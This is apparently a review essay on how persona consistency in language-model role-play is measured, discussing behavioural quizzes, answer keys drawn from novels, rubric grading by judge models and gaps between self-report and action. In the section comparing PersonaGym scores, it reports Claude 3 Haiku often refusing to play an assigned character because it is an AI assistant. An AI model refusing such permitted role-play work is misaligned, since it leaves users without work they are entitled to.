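To answer a behavioural question, a reader must treat a trait as a general rule, decide whether the situation falls under it, check whether anything else about the character favours a different response, and then choose an action. In *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing*, Peng and Shang (2025) turn part of this reasoning into program code. A language model rewrites each paragraph of a character's profile as if-then rules. For Alex, one rule might be that if someone compliments him, he deflects or changes the subject. In each new scene, the answering model decides whether the condition is true, false or unknown, and writes a response based on the rules that apply.

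A rule like this still leaves the last step open, because there are many ways to deflect a compliment. Suppose Alex's manager thanks him in a meeting for getting the company's email working again, and a multiple-choice question offers five actions:

| What Alex does | Does it fit the description? |
|---|---|
| Thanks her and explains how he found the fault | No, he accepts the praise |
| Replies that the first thing he tried happened to work | Yes, he credits luck |
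| Says that it was a very simple fault | Yes, he plays down the achievement |
| Asks when the new laptops will arrive | Yes, he changes the subject |
| Says nothing and looks at his notes | Probably, since he avoids the praise |

The description rules out the first action, but the other four all fit it. If the answer key is the reply about luck, a model that chose each of those four equally often would score 0.25 on this question without leaving character. In a quiz that repeats the question after every turn, its changing answers would also look like drift.

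Sometimes the description doesn't even narrow the choice. Suppose the manager praises Alex and blames a trainee for the fault. Alex could change the subject, which would let him escape the praise but leave the trainee with the blame, or he could defend the trainee, which would prolong a conversation he wants to end. His description doesn't mention loyalty or courage, so a reader can't tell which he would do.

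Other characters are unpredictable by design. Peng and Shang allow random choices in their rules, and their example is a whimsical robot that reacts positively half the time and negatively the other half. No single reply from the robot could be wrong, so a tester would have to collect many replies and check the proportions.

A tester who wants a question to have one correct answer can choose the other options to make that answer clear. If the reply about luck appeared beside four versions of Alex accepting the praise, nobody who had read the description would dispute the correct answer. But the question would be easy, since a model would only have to notice that Alex dislikes praise. The tester could instead ask which of the five actions Alex would *not* take, because only one conflicts with his description. The question-writing prompt that Abdulhai and colleagues published doesn't require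 either precaution.

Researchers have also tried taking the answer key from a story in which the character has already made the choice, or dropping the key and grading each reply on a scale.

### Decisions from novels

*Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test called LIFECHOICE, built from 1,462 decisions in 388 novels. GPT-4 used study guides written by literary experts to find a turning point for each main character, identify the motive, and write a question with four options. One option was the character's choice in the novel, and the other three were things another person might plausibly do. Ten students then removed poor questions.

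One question is about Jean Valjean, the former convict in *Les Misérables*, who now lives under a new identity as a respected mayor. A court is about to convict another man who has been mistaken for him. Valjean can keep silent, persuade the man to flee, look for a legal loophole, or go to court and reveal who he is. The correct answer is the last one, because that is what he does in the book.

The answering model received a profile drawn only from the part of the novel before the decision. Xu and colleagues also gave three students questions about six novels they had never heard of:

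| What the reader had to work from | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The full text before the decision | 92% | not tested |
| A description plus passages chosen to suit the decision | 75% | 68% |
| A description plus passages from a simpler search | 67% | 63% |

The students' results suggest that a novel usually determines what a character would choose, but a summary of the character often doesn't. With only a profile, the students missed a quarter to a third of the questions, so much of GPT-4's shortfall probably came from the profile rather than from poor reasoning. The test was small, but it matters for persona quizzes because their descriptions can be much shorter. These profiles ran to as many as 5,000 tokens, while Alex's is three sentences long.

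A description also helps more with some decisions than with others. With only a machine-written description, GPT-4 was right about 62% of the decisions that depended on personality, but only 34% of those that depended on puzzles and secrets, where guessing would give 25%. A tester who has only a description should therefore avoid situations whose outcome depends on past events.

When Xu and colleagues added the character's motive to expert-written descriptions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 55% to 90%. But some of the motives give away the answer. Valjean's, for example, states that he decides to turn himself in. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 can infer an action from a motive.

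Inferring a character's motive from a decision is uncertain too. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) tested models on this. GPT-4 was right 58% of the time with profiles it had written and 63% with reference profiles, while people were right 73% of the time.

Newer models do much better on LIFECHOICE. GPT-5.4 scored 87% on a sample of 100 questions in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Some of that score may come from the model remembering the books. To limit this, Xu and colleagues replaced names with placeholders and left out books with more than 5,000 reviews on Douban, a Chinese website, because GPT-4 did noticeably better on those. But a novel can be well known in English and still have few reviews on Douban, and the example Sun and colleagues print keeps the character's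 name and the book's title.

The same example shows that the keyed answer may not be the only good one. A professor threatens to expel Amelia Choquet, a police cadet, from the academy unless she has sex with him. She can give in, refuse and stand up to him, report him, or try to transfer. The keyed answer is that she refuses. Sun and colleagues call all four options psychologically plausible, and she could both refuse the professor and report him. The author could have had Amelia report him without making her a different person. Xu and colleagues also concede that authors sometimes give characters illogical choices.

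Letting the model answer in its own words and giving partial credit reduces this problem. Peng and Shang took 5,141 scenes with 83 characters from fan-written summaries of series such as *Game of Thrones* and *Fullmetal Alchemist*. The answering model reads the character's profile and the scene, then predicts the character's next action. A judge model gives the prediction 100 points if what happened in the story implies it, 0 if what happened contradicts it, and 50 otherwise. *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* (2026) uses the same scoring for 20,778 pairs of scenes and actions, which include minor actions as well as key ones.

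*BOOKMARKS* (2026) replaces the single grade with five yes-or-no judgements, on emotion, immediate purpose, reasoning, stance and content. Suppose that Alex credits luck in the story's meeting, but the model predicts he will say the fault was simple. The prediction would be wrong about the content but would probably match on emotion and purpose, since in both versions he is uncomfortable and trying to escape the praise.

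These tests still rely on models for more than grading. In Peng and Shang's benchmark, according to *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026), GPT-4.1 picks out the actions, removes spoilers from the profiles, and writes a question for each scene to keep the answer on topic. But the model doesn't invent what the character did. This approach can't be used for Alex because there is no story about him.

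### Grading on a scale

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that works for any persona, with or without a story. The May 2025 revision covers ten models and 200 personas. Most of the personas are a single line written by GPT-4o, such as "A 41-year-old scientist from London who loves hiking".

For each persona, GPT-4o first picks suitable settings from a list of 150, which includes weddings, hiking trails and hackathons. It then writes ten questions for each of five tasks, which makes 10,000 questions in all:

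| Task | What the answering model has to do |
|---|---|
| Expected Action | Choose what the character would do in the setting |
| Action Justification | Explain why the character did something |
| Persona Consistency | Answer direct questions about the character's attributes |
| Linguistic Habits | Speak as the character would |
| Toxicity Control | Stay civil when a question is provocative |

The answering model gets the persona in its system prompt and then the questions, with no conversation beforehand. The scores therefore show how well a model takes on a character, but not whether it drifts out of character as a conversation goes on.

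Before grading, a model writes a sample answer for each score from 1 to 5, tailored to the persona and the question. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, then read the reply along with the persona, the question, the written criteria and the samples. The final score is the average of their grades. For Expected Action, a reply scores 1 if the action is completely inconsistent with the persona, 3 if it is reasonable but wrong in minor details, and 5 only if it contains "the optimal action out of all reasonable actions".

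The prompt tells the judges to choose the score whose sample answer most resembles the reply. In effect, the samples are five answer keys worth different numbers of points, so the outcome depends heavily on what the model puts in them. One set of samples is for a 26-year-old barista from Mexico City who is writing her first novel. She is at a library looking for inspiration, and the question is how she chooses books and takes notes:

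| Score | What she does in the sample answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Picks books at random |
| 2 | Looks for colourful covers and reads the first few pages |
| 3 | Looks for authors she admires and notes interesting plot points |
| 4 | Looks in her own genre, reads summaries, and notes themes and character development |
| 5 | Picks books that suit her novel, reads them thoroughly, and takes detailed notes on technique |

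This scale measures diligence. Nothing in the description indicates that she is methodical, and plenty of novelists find ideas by opening books at random. A graded rubric allows partial credit for more than one action, which a single answer key can't do, but someone still has to decide which action deserves the top score. Here, a model assigned the top score with no support from the description.

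### Checking the grades against people's

Samuel and colleagues had five people grade 1,500 replies, covering 100 personas played by GPT-3.5, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. The graders agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. On Expected Action, the rank correlation between their scores and the judge models' scores was 0.76, 0.80 or 0.85, depending on the answering model. On Persona Consistency, the correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.85.

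The behavioural task had the steadier agreement, which is surprising because a direct question about an attribute should be easier to grade. The reason may be that most replies to the direct questions scored close to 5. With so little variation, a few small disagreements can change the ranking a lot.

The people used the same rubric as the judge models, so the agreement between them suggests that the models applied it much as people would. It doesn't show whether the rubric gave 5 points to the right action. To find out, the researchers could have asked people to read only the persona and the question and predict what the character would do. If their predictions had differed widely, the question would have had no single best answer.

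### What the scores can be compared with

Nine of the ten models scored lower on Expected Action than on Persona Consistency:

| Model | Expected Action | Action Justification | Persona Consistency | Average of all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 3.87 | 3.96 | 4.12 | 3.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.28 | 4.31 | 4.70 | 4.38 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.32 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 4.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.43 | 4.55 | 4.77 | 4.49 |
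| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.28 | 2.47 | 3.47 | 3.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 4.52 | 4.81 | 4.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.20 | 4.51 | 4.67 | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.20 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.12 | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.36 |
| GPT-4.5 | 4.21 | 4.57 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The exception, Claude 3 Haiku, often refused to play a character on the grounds that it was an AI assistant without personal experience. This lowered its scores on direct questions and justifications but not on Expected Action, perhaps because a model can suggest what to do without claiming to be the character.

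The action and attribute tasks use different rubrics, so a point on one isn't necessarily worth the same as a point on the other. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 4.20 on actions and 4.67 on attributes, but this doesn't show that it is worse at working out what a character would do than at knowing who the character is. An action has to be the best of all the reasonable ones to earn a 5, while a question about a character's age has only one right answer. A reply that everyone considered in character could easily score 4 on actions because the sample answer for 5 was more thorough. To compare the two abilities, a tester would need a common reference, such as the scores that human actors get on each task.

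Later results also suggest that the gap depends on the set-up. In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran PersonaGym with GPT-4o as the only judge. GPT-4o scored 4.98 on Expected Action and 4.96 on Persona Consistency, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.90 on both. GPT-4o was grading its own replies, but they still scored 4.90 and 4.84 when Claude graded them. Scores this close to 5 leave hardly any room for a gap. GPT-4o is unlikely to be so much better than GPT-4.5, which scored 4.21 on Expected Action in the original study, so the two studies probably differed in how strictly they graded.

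Comparisons between models in the original table need care too. Llama-3-8B, a small model, has the highest score on Expected Action, and all ten scores are within 0.56 points of one another. The four newest models have standard deviations of about 0.16 on this task, compared with 0.49 to 0.84 for the other six. This gap suggests that the researchers may have calculated the two groups' figures differently.

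### Particular people and typical ones

A question about an "expected" action may reward a model for playing a type of person instead of a particular one. The sample personas in *PersonaGym* include two doctors from Tokyo who love hiking, one aged 70 and the other 72. Nothing in these descriptions would lead the two to behave differently. A judge deciding what either of them would do at a wedding can only draw on general ideas about doctors, hikers, older people and Tokyo.

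One of the printed replies shows what this can lead to, although it comes from the task on speech. Llama-2-13B, playing an Australian environmental lawyer arguing a case in court, opened with "G'day, Your Honor" and scored 4.5, while two speeches that were more conventional scored 4.0. Samuel and colleagues think the reply did well partly because of its Australian colloquialisms, but a real lawyer probably wouldn't greet a judge that way. The human graders gave the same scores as the judge models, so checking against people doesn't remove the problem if the graders share the models' stereotype.

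The word "optimal" raises another problem, because people often don't do what is best for them. Alex's career would benefit if he thanked his manager and explained how he had fixed the email. Samuel and colleagues address this by taking the idea of an optimal action from decision theory but defining it as the best choice "within their persona constraints". On this reading, the best action for Alex is the one that best suits a man who can't accept praise, and a grader should mark down a confident speech.

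This answer works for Alex because his description includes the habit. It works less well for the barista in the library, whose description doesn't include how she reads. Without a habit to constrain them, the sample answers default to what a sensible, hard-working writer would do. The typical action may well be the best single guess in such a case, but a rubric that deducts points for every other action treats that guess as a fact about the character.

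Samuel and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that personas can reinforce stereotypes through caricature. They present this as a risk to the groups portrayed, but it is also a measurement problem, because a test that rewards typical behaviour would give a high score to a simulator that lacks individual variation. Sun and colleagues, citing earlier work, list this lack of variation among the faults of current simulators.

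Answer keys taken from novels make it somewhat harder for a model to score well by playing a stock type, because an author can make a character act against type. The results from LIFECHOICE fit this. GPT-4 did well on science fiction, fantasy and romance, and poorly on crime and mystery novels. Xu and colleagues suggest that characters in the first three genres often follow fixed patterns, while those in crime and mystery novels often behave unusually.

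### Asking every character the same questions

Scenarios written for each persona can test habits that matter for that character, but some characters may get harder scenarios than others. Replacing GPT-4o as the question writer made little difference to PersonaGym's scores in a small test, but the questions could still be harder for some personas than for others. *SPASM* avoids this problem by asking every character the same three questions: what values guide its decisions in the present situation, how it usually copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it at this stage of life.

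None of these questions needs a key. Alex's description doesn't mention how he copes with stress, so a grader couldn't say whether he works late or phones a friend. *SPASM* only compares his later answers with his first one:

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

Here, a separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Identical answers give a drift of 0. If Alex first says he works late and later says he phones a friend, the drift rises, even though both answers fit his description.

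The questions also ask Alex to describe what he usually does under stress, rather than to choose an action in a specific scenario, such as the email failing ten minutes before a board meeting. A general description is easier to repeat in the same words, but it may not match what the character does when something goes wrong.

Another weakness of the question about values is that it refers to "this situation", while the measure relies on questions that don't depend on the topic of the conversation. A client who first asks for help with a debt and later mentions a divorce could reasonably name different values after the topic changes.

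The three questions don't always give the same result either. The researchers tested labeling each line of the conversation as the character's own or the partner's. With 50 personas and three conversations each, this reduced drift on values and coping for all three models. On motivation, it helped GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus but made no reliable difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing DeepSeek only on motivation would have missed the method's benefits.

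## Does a model that describes its character correctly also act like it?

Suppose that a model playing Alex agrees that he finds praise uncomfortable, and predicts that he would change the subject if his manager thanked him. Both answers fit his description. But they don't show what the model will write when a manager does thank Alex, halfway through a conversation about something else. A tester can collect three kinds of evidence about this habit:

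| Evidence | What happens in the test | In-character result |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The tester asks Alex how far he agrees that he enjoys praise | He disagrees |
| Predicted action | The tester asks what he would do if his manager thanked him in a meeting | He answers that he would change the subject |
| Observed action | Alex is discussing an order for laptops when his manager thanks him for fixing the email | He changes the subject |

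A behavioural question asks the model to predict what it would do. The model writes text in all three cases, but the prompts differ in how clearly they point to the relevant line of the description. A question about praise points to it, whereas in the conversation about laptops the model has to deal with an order and apply the line without being prompted to.

Some tests fall between prediction and observation. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), a model in character decides how much money to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it. Sending money is an action in the game, but the prompt also tells the model to base its decision on the persona and to state its belief, desire and intention.

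### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models questionnaires about these traits and about self-control, then set them tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists would expect in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

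The models in that experiment had no assigned persona. The researchers also gave models personas built from lists of trait words, such as words for an agreeable person, and tested whether the models' answers revealed which persona they had. Their answers to the questionnaires clearly did. Models with the agreeable persona rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they were hardly more likely to abandon their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Models with a persona that had strong self-control also rated themselves accordingly, but they did not turn over reliably fewer cards.

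These personas may not have acted out of character. An agreeable person may still hold firm on a moral question, and a list of agreeable adjectives isn't enough to tell whether a persona would. Broad traits only weakly predict single actions in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Two later studies tried to rule out this explanation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares how strongly 25 models agree with statements about their preferences to what they choose in scenarios derived from those statements. The self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another in the scenarios. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, replaced the human traits with ones derived from how language models behave. The gap between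 self-report and behavior remained for every trait except verbosity. However, both studies tested models answering as themselves, with no persona description to consult.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

A question about a specific behaviour predicts that behaviour better than a question about a broad trait. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. A Big Five questionnaire might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a specific question asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game. The researchers ran each of 11 models about 54 times per task, varying the settings and system prompts, and checked whether the answers and the behaviour changed together.

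When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between the model's answers and its behavior was 0.40 on three of the four tasks, about as high as in studies of people. The Big Five answers predicted almost none of its behavior. On the remaining task, a test of implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias correlated with more stereotyped responses.

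The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation across separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a contrary opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Reporting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In a fresh conversation, the link between models' self-descriptions and how readily they gave in to other people's opinions disappeared, because the questionnaire was no longer there to influence their behaviour. The questionnaires came in opposing versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever approach they had just been asked about. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clear positive link.

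When the models played 30 different characters, their stated intentions usually became more stable from one conversation to the next, but none of the nine models that had lost the link between intentions and actions regained it. The researchers chose the characters for variety, though, so many of the descriptions may have offered little guidance on card games or on resisting other people's opinions. A mismatch between intention and action is a departure from the character only if the description covers that behaviour.

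These results affect when to ask the quiz questions. If a tester asks Alex how he takes compliments and then compliments him in the same conversation, he may deflect the compliment because he has just said he would. The tester can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the conversation, but the answer then comes from a different context and may not predict what Alex does in the original.

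### When description and prediction agree

Descriptions and predicted actions can agree closely when both come from an assigned persona. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, along with 200 personas drawn from users' conversations with chatbots. Each persona described itself once and acted twice, and all the measures covered the same six narrow traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and emotional volatility:

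| Measure | What the persona does | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Rates 18 statements on a five-point scale | Fixed key, with the median of five rounds |
| Scenario choices | Chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations | Fixed points for each option |
| Open answers | Recounts concrete behaviour in reply to 18 prompts | Average of three grades from a judge model |

For each persona, the researchers correlated the six trait scores from the self-description with the six from each of the other measures. For the well-known characters, the average correlation ranged from 0.92 when the prompt stated the character's traits outright to 0.74 when it contained only quotations with the name removed.

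The researchers also compared the characters with one another, one trait at a time. Self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.80 with scenario choices and 0.71 with open answers. The scenario result is especially useful because no judge model graded the choices. Contreras warns that judge models can agree with a model's description of itself when human raters don't.

These correlations measure only whether self-ratings and behaviour scores follow the same pattern. If Alex rated himself 2, 3 and 4 on three traits and his choices scored 3, 4 and 5, the correlation would be perfect, even though his choices scored one point higher on every trait. A stricter statistic that penalises such differences gave 0.75 for the scenario choices and 0.59 for the open answers.

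A persona can also agree with itself while getting the character wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked the well-known characters against personality ratings from visitors to a website:

| What the model received | Agreement with its own self-description | Agreement with the website's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Name and stated traits | 0.89–0.93 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Quotations only | 0.65–0.78 | 0.47–0.55 |

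The ranges cover the four models. The website's ratings are rough, which lowers the figures in the last column. Even so, when a model had to infer the character from quotations, its responses were noticeably more consistent with each other than with people's ratings of the character.

Both behavioural measures rely on what the persona says, not on observed actions. In a scenario, it chooses what it would do, and in an open answer, it tells a story about what it has done. The same model produces all the answers, so a general habit, such as avoiding extreme responses, could raise the agreement between self-description and behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that personas' behaviour matched their own self-descriptions better than those of other personas, which a general habit can't explain. But they acknowledge that they can't separate the persona's contribution from the model's style.

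The persona description probably explains the contrast with the studies of models answering as themselves. The model can consult the same text for both answers, and the agreement was closest when that text named the traits. Two correct quiz answers may therefore not be independent evidence. If Alex's model correctly reports that he avoids praise and then predicts that he would change the subject, it may have used the same line of the description twice.

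### Traits that go against a model's habits

A model that is polite by default will seem to follow the description of a polite character even if it ignores the description. To deal with this, Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave characters opposite values of the same attribute in *MatrAIx*, a system for testing products on simulated users. They tested ten attributes, mostly of style, such as politeness, humour, emoji and code comments. For each attribute, five characters had one value and five had the opposite.

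The characters completed tasks in surveys, chats, websites and desktop programs, which made 400 trials for each model. A judge model read the record of each trial and decided whether the behaviour matched the description:

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 96% | 91% |
| Chat | 92% | 82% |
| Website | 95% | 68% |
| Desktop program | 83% | 76% |
| **All trials** | **91.5%** | **79.2%** |

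Both models usually behaved as described. Many of the failures occurred where the description conflicted with the model's usual manner. In the desktop tasks, Opus 4.8 stayed polite when playing all five characters who were supposed to be impolite. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce a long-winded character in any of 20 attempts, and rewording the task to invite longer answers barely helped. Opus 4.8 was the only judge, including of its own behaviour, which is a weakness of the test.

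A behavioural question could easily miss these failures, because a model can describe a manner without adopting it. GPT-5.6 Sol could correctly predict, in one short sentence, that its character would ramble for ten minutes. Similarly, Alex's model can predict that he would deflect a compliment, but a helpful assistant usually responds to one by saying thank you.

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, found the same tendency towards agreeable behaviour in five older open models. The models portrayed happy characters and most occupations well, but antagonistic and careless characters less well.

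A model's own tendencies can also determine its predictions. In another MatrAIx study, about 1,000 personas answered a survey about a product's new price. When GPT-5.5 played the personas, 98.3% hesitated to buy, compared with 27.0% when Opus 4.8 played them. The spending habits in the descriptions made no detectable difference, and under Opus 4.8 the cost-sensitive personas hesitated least. A tester who saw only GPT-5.5's cost-sensitive personas might have concluded that they were staying in character.

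Other attributes did affect the answers. Four groups of personas were asked whether they would keep using an AI chatbot, and with all three models in the project, the groups' answers followed the order of how trusting their descriptions made them. Li and colleagues conclude that persona effects are clearest when the attribute is directly relevant to the task.

### Situations that don't bring out the character

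Even a model that follows its description may have no occasion to show it. Reusens and colleagues gave their models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics. Each persona answered a survey, wrote an essay and social media posts, replied to single questions, and took part in a short conversation. GPT-4o labelled the open-ended texts, for example as happy or sad. The researchers measured how mixed the labels were:

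entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

P(x) is the share of replies with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. If all ten replies sound happy, the entropy is 0. If nine sound happy and one sounds sad, it is 0.47, and an even split gives 1. Lower entropy means the replies are more consistent, but they may not fit the persona. A model given a sad persona would also score 0 if it always sounded happy, so the researchers checked separately which traits the replies expressed.

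The personas were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts, and consistency in one format was mostly a poor predictor of consistency in another. In single replies and short conversations, traits in the persona description were statistically no more consistent than traits it didn't mention.

This failure is less serious than it sounds, because much of it came from replies that showed no clear trait, which the researchers counted as inconsistent. The questions were about subjects such as work, family and music, and a character with strong political views has little reason to mention them when asked what music he likes. Traits missing from the description could also look consistent because the models were cheerful and agreeable by default. When a character replied twice instead of once, consistency rose slightly, probably because there was more text in which the persona could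 appear.

A behavioural question puts the model in a situation where the trait matters, so that its answer gives evidence about the trait. Because the situation is chosen to call for the trait, the answer can't show how often the trait would appear without prompting.

### From predicted choices to actions

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a behavioural answer predicts an action. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits on 20 model configurations. The model receives a profile with hundreds of attributes, including the one relevant to the task, but the task never mentions that trait or reveals that it is a test.

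One task, for a vegan character, has four versions. In the survey, the character chooses a dish in each of three questions, and all three must be vegan. In the chat, an assistant suggests dinners and tries to tempt the character with salmon. In the other two versions, the character orders a meal on a website or in a desktop program, and software checks the order. The survey is much like a set of behavioural questions, since the character chooses dishes without ordering any, while the orders in the last two versions are observed actions.

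The leading models usually acted on a trait that nobody had mentioned. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which didn't take the desktop tasks, scored lowest at 50.5%.

Some tasks involved several traits at once, which a quiz question rarely does. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1% of the tasks with one trait but only 40.8% of those with several, typically three. This drop could have happened without the traits interfering with one another, because a model with a 72.1% chance of following each of three unrelated traits would follow all three only about 37% of the time. GPT-6 Astra passed 80.6% of the tasks with several traits, far more than the 58% that the same calculation gives for it.

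To compare the four settings fairly, Huang and colleagues selected 140 scenarios that six OpenAI configurations had completed in every setting. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% of them in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9% in all four. If Astra's results in the four settings had been unrelated, it would have passed about 52% of the scenarios in all four. Success in one setting therefore makes success in the others more likely, but doesn't guarantee it.

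Huang and colleagues conclude that testers can't infer from dialogue how faithfully a model follows a persona, but their results support only the weaker claim that dialogue is an imperfect guide. In the matched scenarios, Astra did about as well in chat (85.7%) as in the survey (85.0%). Across the whole benchmark, chat was the hardest setting for 15 of the 20 configurations, partly because the other speaker tried to talk the character out of its preferences. The median pass rate on food tasks fell from 81% in surveys to 49% in chat. On tasks about attitudes to risk, it rose from 75% to 90%, although the tasks weren't the same in both settings.

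The benchmark also doesn't ask the character whether it is vegan, so it compares predicted choices with actions, not descriptions with actions.

### How much does a behavioural answer predict?

The counts for the 140 scenarios allow a rough estimate. This table shows how often the model acted in character in the desktop program, depending on its survey answer to the same scenario:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
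|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 112 of 140 (80%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |
| After an in-character survey answer | 102 of 119 (86%) | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| After an out-of-character survey answer | 10 of 21 (48%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

A correct survey answer raised the chance of an in-character action by only five or six percentage points, while a wrong answer lowered it by about 30. There were few wrong answers, but the pattern suggests that a wrong behavioural answer is a useful warning and that a correct one adds little to what the tester would already expect.

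A model can describe its character correctly and still fail a desktop task for reasons unrelated to the persona, because these tasks also require it to read a screen and click in the right place. In other cases, the model makes a choice that doesn't fit the character. For example, when playing a character who distrusts social media, Astra and Opus 5.5 set up a new device without difficulty but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps.

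Results also vary by chance. When Huang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with two other GPT-6 models, 8% to 26% of the results changed between runs, depending on the model and setting. Astra's survey and desktop results differed in 19% of the matched scenarios, so much of that difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

A vegan's choice of dinner is also easier to grade than most of what Alex does. Several reactions to praise, for example, fit his persona description. If he predicts one of them and then shows another, his action fails when graded against his prediction but passes when graded against the description.

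## Does the quiz score match what the model says in conversation?

Abdulhai and colleagues scored the same conversations with a quiz and with prompt-to-line consistency, so their results show whether a model that answers correctly also speaks in character. Three small models played a student with a teacher, a patient with a therapist, and a person chatting with a stranger. The conversations ran to 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines, counting both speakers, and there were several hundred in each setting. The researchers then tested two larger models on a sample of 30 conversations. In this table, "lines" means prompt-to-line consistency:

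| Model | Student: quiz | Student: lines | Patient: quiz | Patient: lines | Open chat: quiz | Open chat: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.870 | 0.511 | 0.854 | 0.665 | 0.780 | 0.871 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.892 | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.863 | 0.793 | 0.955 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.779 | 0.657 | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.893 | 0.973 | 0.767 | 0.459 | 0.804 | 0.989 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.913 | 0.946 | 0.771 | 0.639 | 0.852 | 0.974 |

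The quiz score is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the share of conversation lines that the judge passed. When Gemma played a student, it answered 87% of the quiz questions correctly, but the judge passed only about half of its lines. Qwen3-32B had similar quiz scores when playing a patient and in open chat, yet the judge passed 46% of its lines in one setting and 99% in the other.

The correlation between quiz scores and line scores is about 0.33 across all 15 pairs, but −0.20 across the nine pairs from the small models. The quiz scores cover a narrower range (0.75 to 0.91) than the line scores (0.46 to 0.99).

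Most of the disagreement between the quiz score and the line score appears when comparing settings. Averaged over the five models, the quiz score is 0.80 for both patients and open chat, but the line score is 0.66 for patients and 0.88 for open chat. Within a setting, the two scores rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.9 for patients, 0.9 for open chat and 0.6 for students. Five models are too few to be sure of this, and some of their quiz scores are less than 0.01 apart. But the pattern suggests that a quiz may help a tester choose between models for a given setting, even though it poorly predicts how many of a character's lines will fit the description.

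### Why the two scores differ

A simulated student's description covers how the student likes to learn, while the conversation is about a subject such as neurons or Napoleon. In one printed sample, a high-school student who is supposed to learn from real-world scenarios and propose case studies makes five remarks about Napoleon's charisma and ruthlessness but never proposes a case study. A model playing this student could still choose "case studies" in a quiz, because the description names them. Gemma's high quiz score and low line score would fit this kind of failure.

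However, the line scores also contain errors. The Napoleon student has a perfect line score of 1.0, although the judge wrote that three of the five lines contradicted the description. The judge put "NO" beside two of those explanations and no verdict beside the third, and the scoring apparently counted all three lines as consistent. In the Zeus sample, the judge made the opposite mistake, and the student lost points for lines that fit the description. Without the transcripts, nobody can tell how much of Gemma's 0.511 comes from the student's behaviour and how much from the judge's mistakes.

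With patients, the problem may be that the descriptions are too short. A therapist asks about feelings and childhood, and a patient described in three sentences has to invent most of the answers. The judge rejected three of Alex's five lines, including one describing his father as a humble man who worried a lot. If the judge treats such additions as contradictions, a model that talks freely loses points in conversation but not in the quiz. Qwen3-32B's patients may also have recovered suddenly in mid-session, the failure that Abdulhai and colleagues set out to study. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

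A model can match its persona more easily in open chat than on the quiz, because much of what people say to a stranger is polite and general. A remark about the beauty of nature or the power of food to connect people fits almost any description, while a quiz question requires one particular answer from a long biography.

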